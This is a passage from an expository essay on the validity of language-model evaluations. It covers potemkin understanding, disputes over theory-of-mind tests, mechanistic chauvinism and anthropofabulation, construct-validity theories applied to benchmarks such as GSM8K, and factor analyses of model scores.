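The two views give different verdicts if the rival accounts predict equally well, perhaps because one is simpler and the other has fewer exceptions. Dennett would say that both judges are right and that each may keep the account that suits their purpose. A realist would say that at most one account correctly describes what happens inside the model, and that the judges should look inside it to find out. They might find that the model adds small numbers and recalls a few large sums, in which case both judges were partly wrong.

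The disagreement over the literary passages is different, because the experts and the lay judges were not making rival predictions. Whether a model can write prose that trained writers prefer is a separate question from whether it can write prose that most readers prefer. Both answers are facts about what readers like, so a realist can accept that they depend on the readers.

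## What a passed test shows

Judges can agree that a model answered every question in an exam correctly and still disagree about what else it can do. They would usually disagree much less about a person with the same score. A game theory student may do well on an exam of only twenty questions, and her teacher will assume that she could answer thousands more. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains what justifies this assumption for people and why it may fail for models.

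### Why exams work for people

Their explanation is that people misunderstand a concept in only a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question can expose the mistake.

To make this precise, they consider every text that is relevant to a concept. For the haiku, this includes every possible poem and every possible definition. They then define three things:

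- An interpretation is a rule that marks each of these texts as valid or invalid. Only one interpretation is correct.
- The human interpretations are the correct one and all the misunderstandings that people could have.
- A keystone set is a minimal set of questions that nobody with a human misunderstanding would get entirely right.

A person who answers every question in a keystone set correctly must therefore understand the concept.

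Mancoridis and colleagues define a haiku as a poem of three lines with 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Suppose people misunderstand this in only two ways. Some expect 5, 8 and 5 syllables, and others accept any poem of three lines. Suppose also that a model has a misunderstanding no person has. It accepts poems with the right pattern, but also any three lines about autumn. The table shows which poems each of them would call a haiku.

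| Interpretation | 5-7-5, about the sea | 5-8-5, about the sea | 4-7-5, about autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | No | No |
| Person who expects 5-8-5 | No | Yes | No |
| Person who accepts any three lines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model that also accepts any three lines about autumn | Yes | No | Yes |

Among people, only those who understand haikus reject the second poem, so that single question is a keystone set. The model also rejects it, but is wrong about the third poem and many others. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Potemkin is said to have built to impress visitors.

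If models can misunderstand a concept only in ways that people can, a keystone set works for models for the same reason it works for people. Otherwise that guarantee doesn't apply, though the exam may still happen to work. For instance, a model that wrongly accepted every poem about the sea would fail the second question. But an evaluator could not infer from the exam's record with people that it would work for models. Mancoridis and colleagues claim slightly more than their argument proves when they write, as they sometimes do, that human exams are valid for models *only* if models misunderstand as people do.

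A model that gets 95% on a random sample of questions from a large bank should get about 95% on another sample from the same bank. It is less certain that the model can use the concept the questions test in other ways, such as writing a haiku or correcting one.

### Defining a concept and using it

To measure how often this step fails, Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time.

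The models then had to use the concepts. They classified examples as genuine or not, generated examples that met certain conditions, and edited examples to make them fit the concept or stop fitting it. The failure rates below cover only the concepts that a model had defined correctly.

| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | About 28% |
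| Generating | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

The classification rate is double the share of wrong answers. A model that guessed would get half of these yes-or-no questions wrong, so doubling gives it a rate of 1. Because the other two rates are not doubled, classification has the highest reported rate even though the models made the fewest errors on it.

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed an ABAB poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, correctly answered that the word didn't rhyme. It is hard to imagine a person giving all three answers.

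Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models were consistent. They asked a model to write either an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation which of the two it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases and o3-mini, a reasoning model, in fewer than 2%. This complicates the theory, which assigns each model one fixed interpretation of a concept, because a model that calls the same poem a haiku on one occasion and not on the next has no fixed interpretation.

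In another test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them and graded their own answers. Claude, for example, correctly wrote that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked its own answer wrong. Across nine models, the grade differed from the expected one about 31% of the time, and o3-mini did no better than average. But the models also had to write slightly wrong answers and then spot the errors. A person who understands family trees could easily miss a slight error, so a wrong grade in this test is weaker evidence of misunderstanding than the rhyme example.

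#### How people would have done

The study's main weakness is that nobody gave the same tasks to people. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply. If so, a definition isn't a keystone even for people. The post also criticises the doubled rates, but it wrongly halves all three columns when the study had doubled only the classification rates.

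Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a keystone set may need more than a definition. In one analysis, they also required a model to classify several examples correctly before counting it as passing. Models that met this requirement were only modestly more likely to get the next ten right. But even a fairly accurate model could easily get at least one of ten wrong.

They also reply, with examples, that people who understood the concepts would not make the mistakes the models made. This is convincing for the rhyme but less so for some other tasks. One game theory task was to invent a game with nine outcomes, all the payoffs different, and a specified number of Pareto optimal outcomes. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse. Many people who know that definition would need several attempts.

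Some of the classification questions were also matters of judgement. In one Reddit post, a young man worried that his girlfriend was secretive about her phone. Three psychologists judged whether he showed "naive cynicism", the tendency to assume that other people's motives are more selfish than one's own, and their majority view became the correct answer. A reader could understand the term and still disagree with that answer.

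The results are good evidence that models from 2024 and early 2025 often failed to use concepts they could define. They don't show how much larger this gap was than in people, or how large it is in current models. Even the critical LessWrong post, however, includes a guess that people would fail less often. The theoretical argument doesn't depend on the exact rates, because a single misunderstanding that people never have is enough to remove the guarantee.

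### The dispute over theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. Psychologists often test it with false-belief tasks. In the best-known task, Sally puts a sandwich on a table and leaves the room, and Anne moves it under the couch. A child who understands false beliefs will say that Sally will look for the sandwich on the table. Children usually begin to pass such tests at about four.

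In 2024, Michal Kosinski compared 11 language models with children on tasks of this kind. GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-olds. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) describes the dilemma Kosinski drew from this: either the tests are valid and the models have a theory of mind, or the models lack one and psychologists need to rethink their tests.

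The psychologist Tomer Ullman argued that it is reasonable to trust the tests when children take them and still doubt a model that passes them. The idea of a keystone set shows why his position is consistent. A false-belief task could rule out every way a child might fail to understand belief without ruling out every way a model might.

Ullman supported his doubts by making small changes to the tasks. In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe that it contains chocolate, and several models gave that answer. Ullman made the bag transparent so that Sam could see the popcorn, but models that had passed the original test still answered that she would believe the label.

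#### The same answers or the same computation

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, think the two sides disagree partly because they ask different questions. Suppose a person sees an action *A* and infers, by some mental computation *f*, that someone is in mental state *M*, so *M* = *f*(*A*). A model reads a description of the same action and uses its own computation *f′* to give the answer *M′* = *f′*(*A*). One question is whether the model's answer matches the person's (*M′* = *M*), and the other is whether the two computations match (*f′* = *f*).

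A system that looks up the product of any two numbers in a stored table could give the same answers as a person who multiplies them, without doing the same computation. According to Hu and colleagues, most of the evidence for theory of mind in language models concerns matching answers, while critics who alter the stories want to know whether the computations match. Hu and colleagues think researchers should concentrate on the computations, because nobody could test every social situation.

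This explains part of the dispute, but altered stories also test a model's answers. A model that says Sam believes a clear bag of popcorn contains chocolate gives a different answer from most people. The two sides therefore also disagree about how many kinds of story a model must get right. The multiplication table likewise matches a person's answers only for the numbers it contains, and a tester could show this by asking about others.

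Hu and colleagues suggest tests that keep the principle the same and change the situation. In the AGENT benchmark, for example, a system may learn from scenes in which a character saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking round a pit. The evaluator then shows it a character who can go through a hole in a barrier instead of round it. The system should predict that the character will use the hole if it has learned that people avoid needless effort, but not if it has only learned about bridges.

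#### Right and wrong for other reasons

A model can also pass a false-belief task without tracking anyone's beliefs. Suppose Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is out. A model might predict that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually in kitchens. An evaluator can check this by swapping the rooms.

Equally, a model might fail the story of the transparent bag because of some auxiliary factor. It may not have connected "transparent" with what Sam can see, or the wording may have misled it. One version adds that Sam cannot smell or taste what is in the bag, which a reader could take as a hint that she has to rely on the label. James Strachan and colleagues found in 2024 that people also do worse on altered stories, though the models' scores fell further behind.

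*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) separates mistakes about what happened in a story from mistakes about what the characters think. In one story, Karen opens a fridge and a microwave, sees chips in the microwave and leaves them there. A model had a correct record of these events but concluded that she was looking for chips. The expected answer was that she probably didn't want them, so the model failed to reason about her goal. If the record had left out the chips, the same wrong answer would have been much weaker evidence about the model's theory of mind.

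#### Later models

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists other changes that made models fail, including translating a story into another language and requiring the model to update beliefs as events unfold. These findings come from several studies, which suggests that the problem went well beyond transparent bags.

Testing newer models on Ullman's stories would reveal little, because they are public and developers may have trained models on them. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn therefore wrote new stories with the same kinds of change for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026). They tested reasoning models, including GPT-5, and ran Claude with reasoning on and off. The reasoning models handled altered stories and differently worded prompts consistently better.

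de Haan and colleagues conclude that the models had become better at finding correct answers and had probably not acquired a fundamentally new kind of reasoning about minds. They cite the finding by Yang Yue and colleagues that reinforcement learning mostly makes models more reliable at problems they could already solve, which later work has disputed. Their own results are compatible with either explanation, because a model could become more robust by using an old method more reliably or by learning a better one.

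Ullman doubted the earlier models because small changes made them fail. The results weaken that objection, but they don't show that the models reason about minds as people do. How much that matters depends on the purpose of the test. A company may only need its chatbot to notice when a customer has a false belief, in which case correct answers to a wide range of new cases are enough. A psychologist who wants to use the model to explain how people understand one another also needs evidence that it works in a similar way. *A validity-guided workflow* likewise calls for more evidence when researchers treat a model as a theory of the human mind than when they use it only as a tool.

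### Unfamiliar methods

Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a model's success because its method isn't human. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic chauvinism, which means taking any substantial difference from the human method as evidence that the model's solution is not general, however well the model performs.

They give the example of a model that has learned a general way to add that differs from the one people use. To add 47 and 36, a person would typically add 7 and 6 to get 13, write down the 3 and carry the 1. The model might instead work out separately that the answer ends in 3 and that it lies between 78 and 87, which leaves only 83.

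Few people add like this, but the method always works if the last digit is right and the estimate narrows the answer to ten consecutive numbers. With eight-digit numbers, the estimate would have to be far more precise relative to the size of the sum, and the method might fail. An evaluator can find out by giving the model longer numbers to add, and she doesn't need to know how people add to do this. If the model keeps getting the sums right, its unusual method is no reason to say that it cannot add.

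A similar dispute concerns grammar. Noam Chomsky and other linguists argue that language models lack real knowledge of syntax because they are statistical systems that predict the next word. But *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) reviews growing evidence that models learn the hierarchical structure of sentences, in which words form phrases and phrases form larger phrases. This evidence counts against the claim that models know only which words tend to follow which.

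The models' computations may still differ from those of human grammar, which matters to someone who wants to explain how people acquire language. But if a linguist defines knowledge of syntax as having the human computations, no sentence that a model writes or judges correctly could count as evidence that it knows syntax. Millière and Rathkopf object to settling the question by definition.

They also consider the objection that humans are the natural yardstick, because humans are the only undisputed example of thought that uses language and because models learned from human writing. They agree that research has to start with human abilities, but think it should use them as a guide to what to look for, not as a list of requirements.

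Mancoridis and colleagues can accept all of this. They use "potemkin" to mean a wrong answer, so a model that classified every poem correctly would have none, however bizarre its method. An unfamiliar method is still a good reason to test more widely, because an exam designed for people may leave out the questions on which that method fails.

### An idealised human

An evaluator who compares only results can still be unfair to a model by overestimating people. The philosopher Cameron Buckner named this mistake anthropofabulation in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013). Evaluators make it when they define an ability in terms of human performance and exaggerate how well people perform.

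Buckner's main example is a dispute over whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. In experiments, chimpanzees took account of what others could see when competing, but largely failed to do so when they had to cooperate. Sceptics such as Daniel Povinelli argued that a theory of mind requires explicit reasoning about mental states across very different situations. But Povinelli conceded that people don't rely on such reasoning in most of their everyday dealings with others. By that standard, people wouldn't be using a theory of mind in most of those dealings either.

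As a remedy, Buckner borrows a principle from David Hume: an explanation of an ability shared by people and animals should apply to both. In practice, researchers should use criteria they can apply fairly to both, and be equally sceptical about both. They should also make the conditions comparable, unlike in some experiments where children sat on the lap of someone they knew while chimpanzees faced strangers through a plastic screen.

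In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) found the same bias in criticism of neural networks. Some critics denied that these networks really learn. They argued that real learners can justify what they have learned from formal definitions, as a mathematics student can in a proof. Buckner points out that, by that standard, children don't really learn to walk or talk.

The bias can affect a test of a language model whenever an evaluator assumes how well people would do instead of measuring it. Ullman assumed that the transparent bag task would be trivial for people, and Mancoridis and colleagues assumed that people who can define a haiku understand haikus. Both assumptions may be close to the truth, but researchers can check them by giving people the same tasks.

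Such a check can show that a standard was too high without showing that the model performs well. Strachan's participants were less reliable on the altered stories than Ullman had assumed, but still more reliable than the models. Buckner himself notes that biased reasoning can lead to the right verdict.

### "It does not do it our way, so it cannot do it"

Both mistakes can support an argument that people often make about models without spelling it out:

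1. People do the task by a certain method.
2. The model does not use that method.
3. Nothing can do the task without that method.
4. Therefore, the model cannot do the task.

The conclusion follows from the second and third lines alone. The claim about people only makes it seem plausible that the method is necessary.

The claim that a model departs from the human method is often uncertain. Psychologists have at least three accounts of how people work out what others are thinking. People may apply a theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, imagine what they themselves would do, or read mental states fairly directly from visible behaviour. Until researchers know which account is right, or when each applies, they can't say with confidence that a model works differently. Methods also vary between people, even in arithmetic, where one person may remember that 7 + 6 is 13 while another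 counts on their fingers.

It can be just as hard to establish that the model uses a different method. A wrong answer to an altered question is some evidence, but the error may have another cause. Whether two methods count as different also depends on the level of detail at which the evaluator compares them. If the physical differences between a computer chip and a brain were enough, no model could ever use our methods. Millière and Rathkopf instead compare what each system computes and the steps it takes. At that level, a model might share more with people than its critics expect, as the evidence on syntax suggests.

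The claim that nothing else could do the task is usually the weakest. Ordinary computers, for example, add extremely well using binary, which few people do. Someone can make the claim true by definition, such as by reserving the term "theory of mind" for systems that reason with a theory of how minds work. A model without such a theory would then lack a theory of mind, but it might still answer correctly when asked what Sam believes.

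A more modest argument avoids these problems. If an evaluator has evidence that a model uses a particular method and that the method gives wrong answers in certain cases, she can conclude that the model will fail in those cases. For example, a stored multiplication table has no answer for numbers outside it. Adding by working out the last digit and estimating the total fails when the estimate is too rough. Neither conclusion depends on how people multiply or add, and the evaluator can test both by giving the model such problems. If the model answers correctly, she was wrong about its method or about when that method fails.

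## The theories built into benchmarks

Anyone who writes a test of reasoning has to decide what reasoning is and how it shows up in an answer. GSM8K, a popular benchmark from 2021, consists of grade-school word problems, such as how many rolls a baker has left after baking 4 trays of 12 and selling 30. A model gets a point if its final number is exactly right. Its makers described the problems as useful for probing models' informal reasoning. A reader could agree that every answer was marked correctly and still doubt that a high score is much evidence of how well a model reasons about a contract or a diagnosis.

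The theory behind a test is easier to see where psychologists disagree. Some benchmarks of moral reasoning reward a model for avoiding harm, which fits the view that morality is basically about harm. Others use a theory that also includes fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Theory Trace Card* that people often treat a good score on either kind as a sign of general moral competence. Nguyen's *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* attributes disputes over whether models understand language to different criteria for understanding. Behaviourists look for correct answers, functionalists look for the right internal processes, and others think that words have meaning only through links to perception and action.

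### How often designers defend their tests

Construct validity is the degree to which a test supports the claims people make about what it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmark makers establish it. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. Then 29 experts selected and reviewed 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

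| What the paper did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Offered evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were of concepts with no agreed definition, such as harmlessness. Reasoning was the most common subject, at 18.5% of the benchmarks.

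These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, they agreed only moderately (average kappa 0.52). The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it gave obscure benchmarks the same weight as famous ones. A paper may contain a good test but offer no evidence of its validity, so the figures are better evidence of how often designers defended their benchmarks than of how many benchmarks are bad.

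Bean and colleagues assessed GSM8K separately and judged it generally valid for grade-school mathematics. They were less sure that it measures logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading and arithmetic. GSM8K's makers gave their own model a calculator for the arithmetic, but another evaluator might not. Models did significantly worse on new problems of the same kind, which suggests that they had seen some of the originals in training.

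### Three accounts of validity

The papers that defended their benchmarks did so in different ways, such as using realistic tasks or comparing the results with those of similar tests. Which evidence matters most depends on what validity is, and psychologists have three main accounts of it.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, held that a construct gets its meaning from a network of laws that connect it to other constructs and, at some points, to things people can observe. Suppose a psychologist has a test of proneness to anxiety. Students with high scores should sweat more when told they have failed an exam, and their friends should rate them as more tense. The scores should have little to do with social class or career plans, because the theory of anxiety predicts no connection. If the results fit this pattern, she can be fairly confident that the test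 measures anxiety.

Cronbach and Meehl compared this process to the history of the thermometer. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what felt hot. The readings then fit so well with other measurements, and later with the theory of heat, that people came to trust the thermometer over their own skin. A good test can likewise gain more authority than the judgements its makers first checked it against.

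Samuel Messick and Michael Kane applied the idea of validity to the conclusions that people draw from a test. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane says that an evaluator should write out the argument that leads from the answers to a conclusion or a use, and then judge whether each step is plausible. Messick also counted the ethical consequences of using the scores as part of validity.

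*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposed a simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores.

#### The accounts applied to GSM8K

Cronbach and Meehl would ask for a theory of reasoning and check GSM8K against it. Under a theory in which reasoning draws on working memory, models with high GSM8K scores should also tend to do well on tests of working memory. GSM8K scores should also correlate more strongly with scores on logic puzzles than with scores on, say, history quizzes.

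Kane would divide the argument into three steps. The answer "18" must earn a point because it is correct, the sampled problems must represent other grade-school problems, and success on those must predict reasoning elsewhere. The last step is by far the weakest. Borsboom and colleagues would require researchers to show that models have an ability to reason and that differences in this ability cause the differences in scores.

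Memorised answers are a problem on all three accounts. They would weaken the link between scores on GSM8K and scores on fresh tests of reasoning, make it harder to infer performance on new problems from performance on the sampled ones, and make exposure to the answers, rather than reasoning, a cause of the scores.

The accounts disagree when scores correlate with other measures as a theory of reasoning predicts, but researchers look inside the models and find only a collection of unrelated tricks. Cronbach and Meehl could keep the construct as long as its predictions held. Borsboom and colleagues would say that the test did not measure reasoning, because the models had no such attribute to cause the scores. For Kane, the test's validity would depend on the conclusion drawn from the scores. There could be a sound argument for letting a model check arithmetic homework at a school, but not for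 letting it check contracts at a law firm.

On Kane's account, the same scores can be valid for one purpose and not for another. Cizek objects in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns: what a score means and whether people should use it for something. GSM8K, for example, could measure arithmetical reasoning perfectly and still be a poor way to choose a tutor, because it gives no credit for a clear explanation.

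### The case for networks

Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* ("nomological" means "concerning laws") that Cronbach and Meehl's account suits language models best. He thinks the causal account demands too much at present, because researchers have found mechanisms inside models for fairly narrow things, such as addition or facts about Paris, but not for anything as broad as reasoning. Kane's account avoids the question of what exists inside a model but gives little help in defining reasoning. Kane himself accepted that claims about theoretical constructs usually need the support of such a network.

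Networks are also easier to build for models than for people, because an evaluator can run the same model on as many tests as her budget allows, while a psychologist can't ask the same volunteers to sit hundreds of them.

For reasoning, Freiesleben would start with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely accepted classification of human mental abilities. It divides reasoning into narrower tasks, such as continuing a sequence, judging a syllogism and planning several steps ahead, and connects it to other abilities such as working memory. Evaluators would write a benchmark for each task and combine the results into a reasoning score, of which GSM8K could supply at most a part. They would then check whether the score correlates with other abilities as the theory predicts.

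The theory's most obvious weakness is that it is about people. Freiesleben replies that people who hear that a model can reason will understand the word in its human sense, so it is reasonable to start from that meaning. But a model may be able to reason without the abilities that accompany reasoning in people, such as storing new long-term memories, for which Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero.

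When results conflict with the network, either the tests or the theory could be at fault, and the results alone don't show which. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because AI researchers are still learning how to validate them. That is reasonable, but evaluators could end up protecting a mistaken theory if they kept replacing the tests until the results agreed with it.

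Borsboom objected that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben answers that a real ability that caused the scores would produce systematic correlations, so a benchmark that lacks them has failed an important check. This justifies using the network to reject bad benchmarks, but it doesn't show whether a benchmark that passes measures reasoning or something else that produces the same correlations.

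People who use different networks may also disagree about the same evidence. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean openly attacking others, and another includes hidden hostility. A result that convinces the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it doesn't. Even psychologists who accept the approach seldom carry it out. According to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few have tested their measures against a network as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

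### Estimating capabilities from many scores

One way to carry it out is with a latent factor model, a statistical model that explains many test scores by a few underlying abilities. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the basic equation:

*x* = *Lf* + *e*

- *x* is the list of a model's scores on the tests.
- *f* is a shorter list of its underlying abilities, called factors.
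- *L* is a table of loadings, which say how strongly each factor affects each score.
- *e* is the part of each score that the factors don't explain, for instance because a question was confusing.

Suppose a model is two standard deviations above average in mathematics and one below average in reading. If a test of word problems has loadings of 0.7 on mathematics and 0.3 on reading, the model's expected score is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) = 1.1 standard deviations above average.

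Researchers observe only the scores, so they estimate the factors and loadings from how scores correlate across many models. If two tests have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on mathematics and share no other factor, their scores should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. A history quiz with a loading of 0.1 on mathematics should correlate with the first test at only 0.08.

Convergent validity requires tests of the same ability to correlate with one another, and discriminant validity requires them to correlate less with tests of other abilities. If a history quiz correlated with mathematics tests as strongly as those tests correlated with each other, researchers would have evidence of a general ability to do well on tests but no reason to speak of a separate mathematical ability.

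#### The same tests in a different population

Factors depend on which models the researchers include. Here are invented scores for four models:

| Model | Size | Mathematics | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small | 20 | 30 |
| B | Small | 30 | 20 |
| C | Large | 70 | 80 |
| D | Large | 80 | 70 |

Across all four models, scores in mathematics and history have a correlation of 0.92, which looks like one general ability. But within each size group, small or large, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at history. Both findings are correct because they describe different groups of models.

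A factor describes how the members of a group differ, and we may learn little from it about what happens inside any one of them. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden make this point about people in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*. The general factor in the table could come entirely from the models' difference in size, even if no single model used a general ability for both subjects.

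Kearns gives further reasons for caution. Developers may release only the models that did well in their own tests, and the set of available models changes quickly. A model's size is also known and predicts much of its performance, and people have no close equivalent.

Attempts to find human abilities in models have had mixed results. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac tried to sort the scores of 591 models into abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, but could not get an acceptable fit. They found one factor that affected every test and accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores, and a second that combined reading and writing with specialised knowledge. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues had found three factors in a sample of 29 models. The two studies used different tests as well as different models, so it is impossible to say how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of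 models.

Freiesleben expects reasoning to be roughly unrelated to emotional intelligence, as in people, but in both studies the scores on most tests rose and fell together. He could argue that the tests are at fault. Kearns, who thinks it is misguided to impose a human theory on models, would blame the theory and thinks researchers should infer models' abilities from the data.

#### Whether the general factor is just size

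Kearns suspected that the general factor was mostly a stand-in for model size. He fitted an ordinary factor model to the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 of the difficult reasoning tasks in BBH. One factor dominated, explaining 72% of the variation that the factors accounted for.

Kearns then added each language model's size to the statistical model and let scores follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. Three factors replaced the dominant one, explaining 41%, 36% and 14%. One mainly affected simple tasks such as counting objects, another affected tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and the third affected tasks such as keeping track of objects as people swapped them. Kearns concluded that the general factor had been an illusion produced by size.

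His own figures support a weaker conclusion. When he used the S-shaped curve without size, he got almost the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. Since adding size made little difference, the curve must have broken up the general factor. In a separate analysis, he removed the part of each score that size could predict. The average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, so the tasks have a good deal in common that the number of parameters doesn't explain. Better training data could account for some of this, since it might improve a model at many tasks without making it larger.

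Kearns also checked whether his factors could predict scores on a task he had left out. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the leading alternative, and his method did better on 12 of the 19 tasks. But if the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 64% of the time, and about 70% of the gap came from a single task. The method is promising, but it has not yet been shown to predict better than the alternative.

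### When the benchmark becomes the definition

Factor analysis starts from benchmark scores, so it can't reveal an ability that no benchmark tests. In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) thinks this problem gets worse over time. Designers turn a broad ability into tasks they can score, and readers treat success on those tasks as evidence of the ability. Developers then build systems that do well on the tasks, and people gradually come to understand the ability as whatever those systems can do. The benchmark then seems valid because the concept of the ability has changed to fit it.

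Kalaitzidis distinguishes this circularity from two more familiar problems, and GSM8K can illustrate all three. Leakage occurs when a model has seen the answers in training, and new questions will expose it. Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it, applies when developers drill a model on word problems until its score no longer reflects its reasoning. "Reasoning" still means what it did before, so a critic can point to the gap between the score and the ability. Circularity would set in if people came to use "reasoning" to mean solving problems like those in GSM8K, since there would then be no gap to notice.

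Something like this may have happened with empathy. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues describe benchmarks that treat a model as empathetic if it can name a speaker's emotion or reply in a matching tone. Psychologists distinguish both from concern for the other person. The change is far from complete, though, because critics still notice what the benchmarks leave out. Bean and colleagues likewise still distinguished grade-school mathematics from logical reasoning after GSM8K had been popular for years. Kalaitzidis's main evidence is a close reading of one proposal, which shows how circularity could arise but not how common it is.

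#### A four-step audit

To prevent circularity, he recommends working from the claim to the test:

1. State the capability that developers claim, as they and the public use the term.
2. Identify the theory of what that capability requires.
3. Work out what the system and its surroundings would have to be like if the theory were true.
4. Check whether the proposed test can tell a system with the required mechanism from one that succeeds without it.

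He applies this to a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for "autonomous learning", in which a system would learn from the world without engineers managing its training. They suggested counting how many attempts a system needs to learn a new task, compared with people, and how many hours of language it must hear to match a child. They appeal to cybernetics, a tradition that treats learning as continuously correcting errors through feedback from the surroundings. Kalaitzidis objects that a system could learn a task in a few attempts because its earlier training had prepared it well, so counting attempts would not show whether it had used feedback as cybernetics requires.

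#### Whether behaviour can reveal a missing mechanism

Behaviour may still reveal the missing mechanism, although the objection is correct about a simple count. Kalaitzidis's own remedy is to observe more behaviour under better conditions. An evaluator could cut off the feedback while the system is learning. A system that relies on feedback should then stop improving, while one that draws only on earlier training should carry on much as before. The evaluator could also change the task and the surroundings in ways that training could not have prepared the system for.

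Cronbach and Meehl recommended similar checks for people. If coaching raises pupils' test scores but not their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual ability. If most errors on a mathematics test come from misreading the questions, a low score is weaker evidence of poor mathematical ability. Neither check requires observing mental processes directly. Such checks could not distinguish two mechanisms that behaved alike under every intervention, but that is much rarer than two systems getting the same score on a fixed benchmark.

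In the third step of the audit, an evaluator whose theory is wrong about what a capability requires may reject a capable system because it works in another way, an error called mechanistic chauvinism. Kalaitzidis says, for example, that some systems with fixed weights cannot have real-time cybernetic feedback. Yet an agent with fixed weights can write a program, run it, read the error message and correct the code. It acts on its surroundings and adjusts to the result, at least for the length of the task. Someone who insists that learning must change the weights would not count this as learning, and the audit can reveal that disagreement but cannot settle it.

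Kalaitzidis accepts that such disagreements will arise and treats them as useful findings. He says evaluators should reject his method if tests designed with it are no better than standard benchmarks at predicting what systems do in genuinely new conditions. So far he offers candidate tests, which still have to be compared with standard benchmarks in this way.

### Stating the theory in advance

Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues propose the Theory Trace Card, which takes much less work. It is a short form that designers publish with a benchmark, and other people can fill one in for an existing benchmark. They designed it for tests of social abilities, such as empathy and moral judgement. In one example, a model reads a short description of someone's situation and chooses a label for the person's emotion. The card lists four components of empathy and shows that the test covers only one, taking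 another person's perspective. A card for a false-belief test would show that the test covers reasoning about beliefs but not about feelings.

The same form would work for GSM8K:

| Part of the card | Possible entry for GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Theory | Cattell–Horn–Carroll, in which reasoning includes continuing sequences, deduction and planning |
| Components tested | Reasoning with quantities over a few steps |
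| Task and scoring | Solve a word problem, with a point for exactly the right number |
| Inference and limits | Supports claims about similar problems, but not about long plans or legal arguments; errors in reading or arithmetic also lower the score |

The card records a theory but does not assess whether it is true. Two designers with rival theories of morality could both fill one in correctly, and a reader could then see why their results differ. Kalaitzidis's audit goes further by checking whether the test could detect the capability that the theory describes. Freiesleben also goes further, and wants evaluators to check the theory's predictions against the scores. Either check would take far more time than filling in a one-page form, so designers are more likely to adopt the card.

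Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues concede that different people may complete the card differently for the same benchmark, and that the card cannot stop readers from taking a word like "empathy" in its full human sense. Its value depends on whether readers draw narrower conclusions when they have it. Researchers could test this by showing two groups the same benchmark score, giving only one group the card, and asking both to predict how the model would behave in situations the benchmark did not cover.

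## Whether standards shift when models meet them

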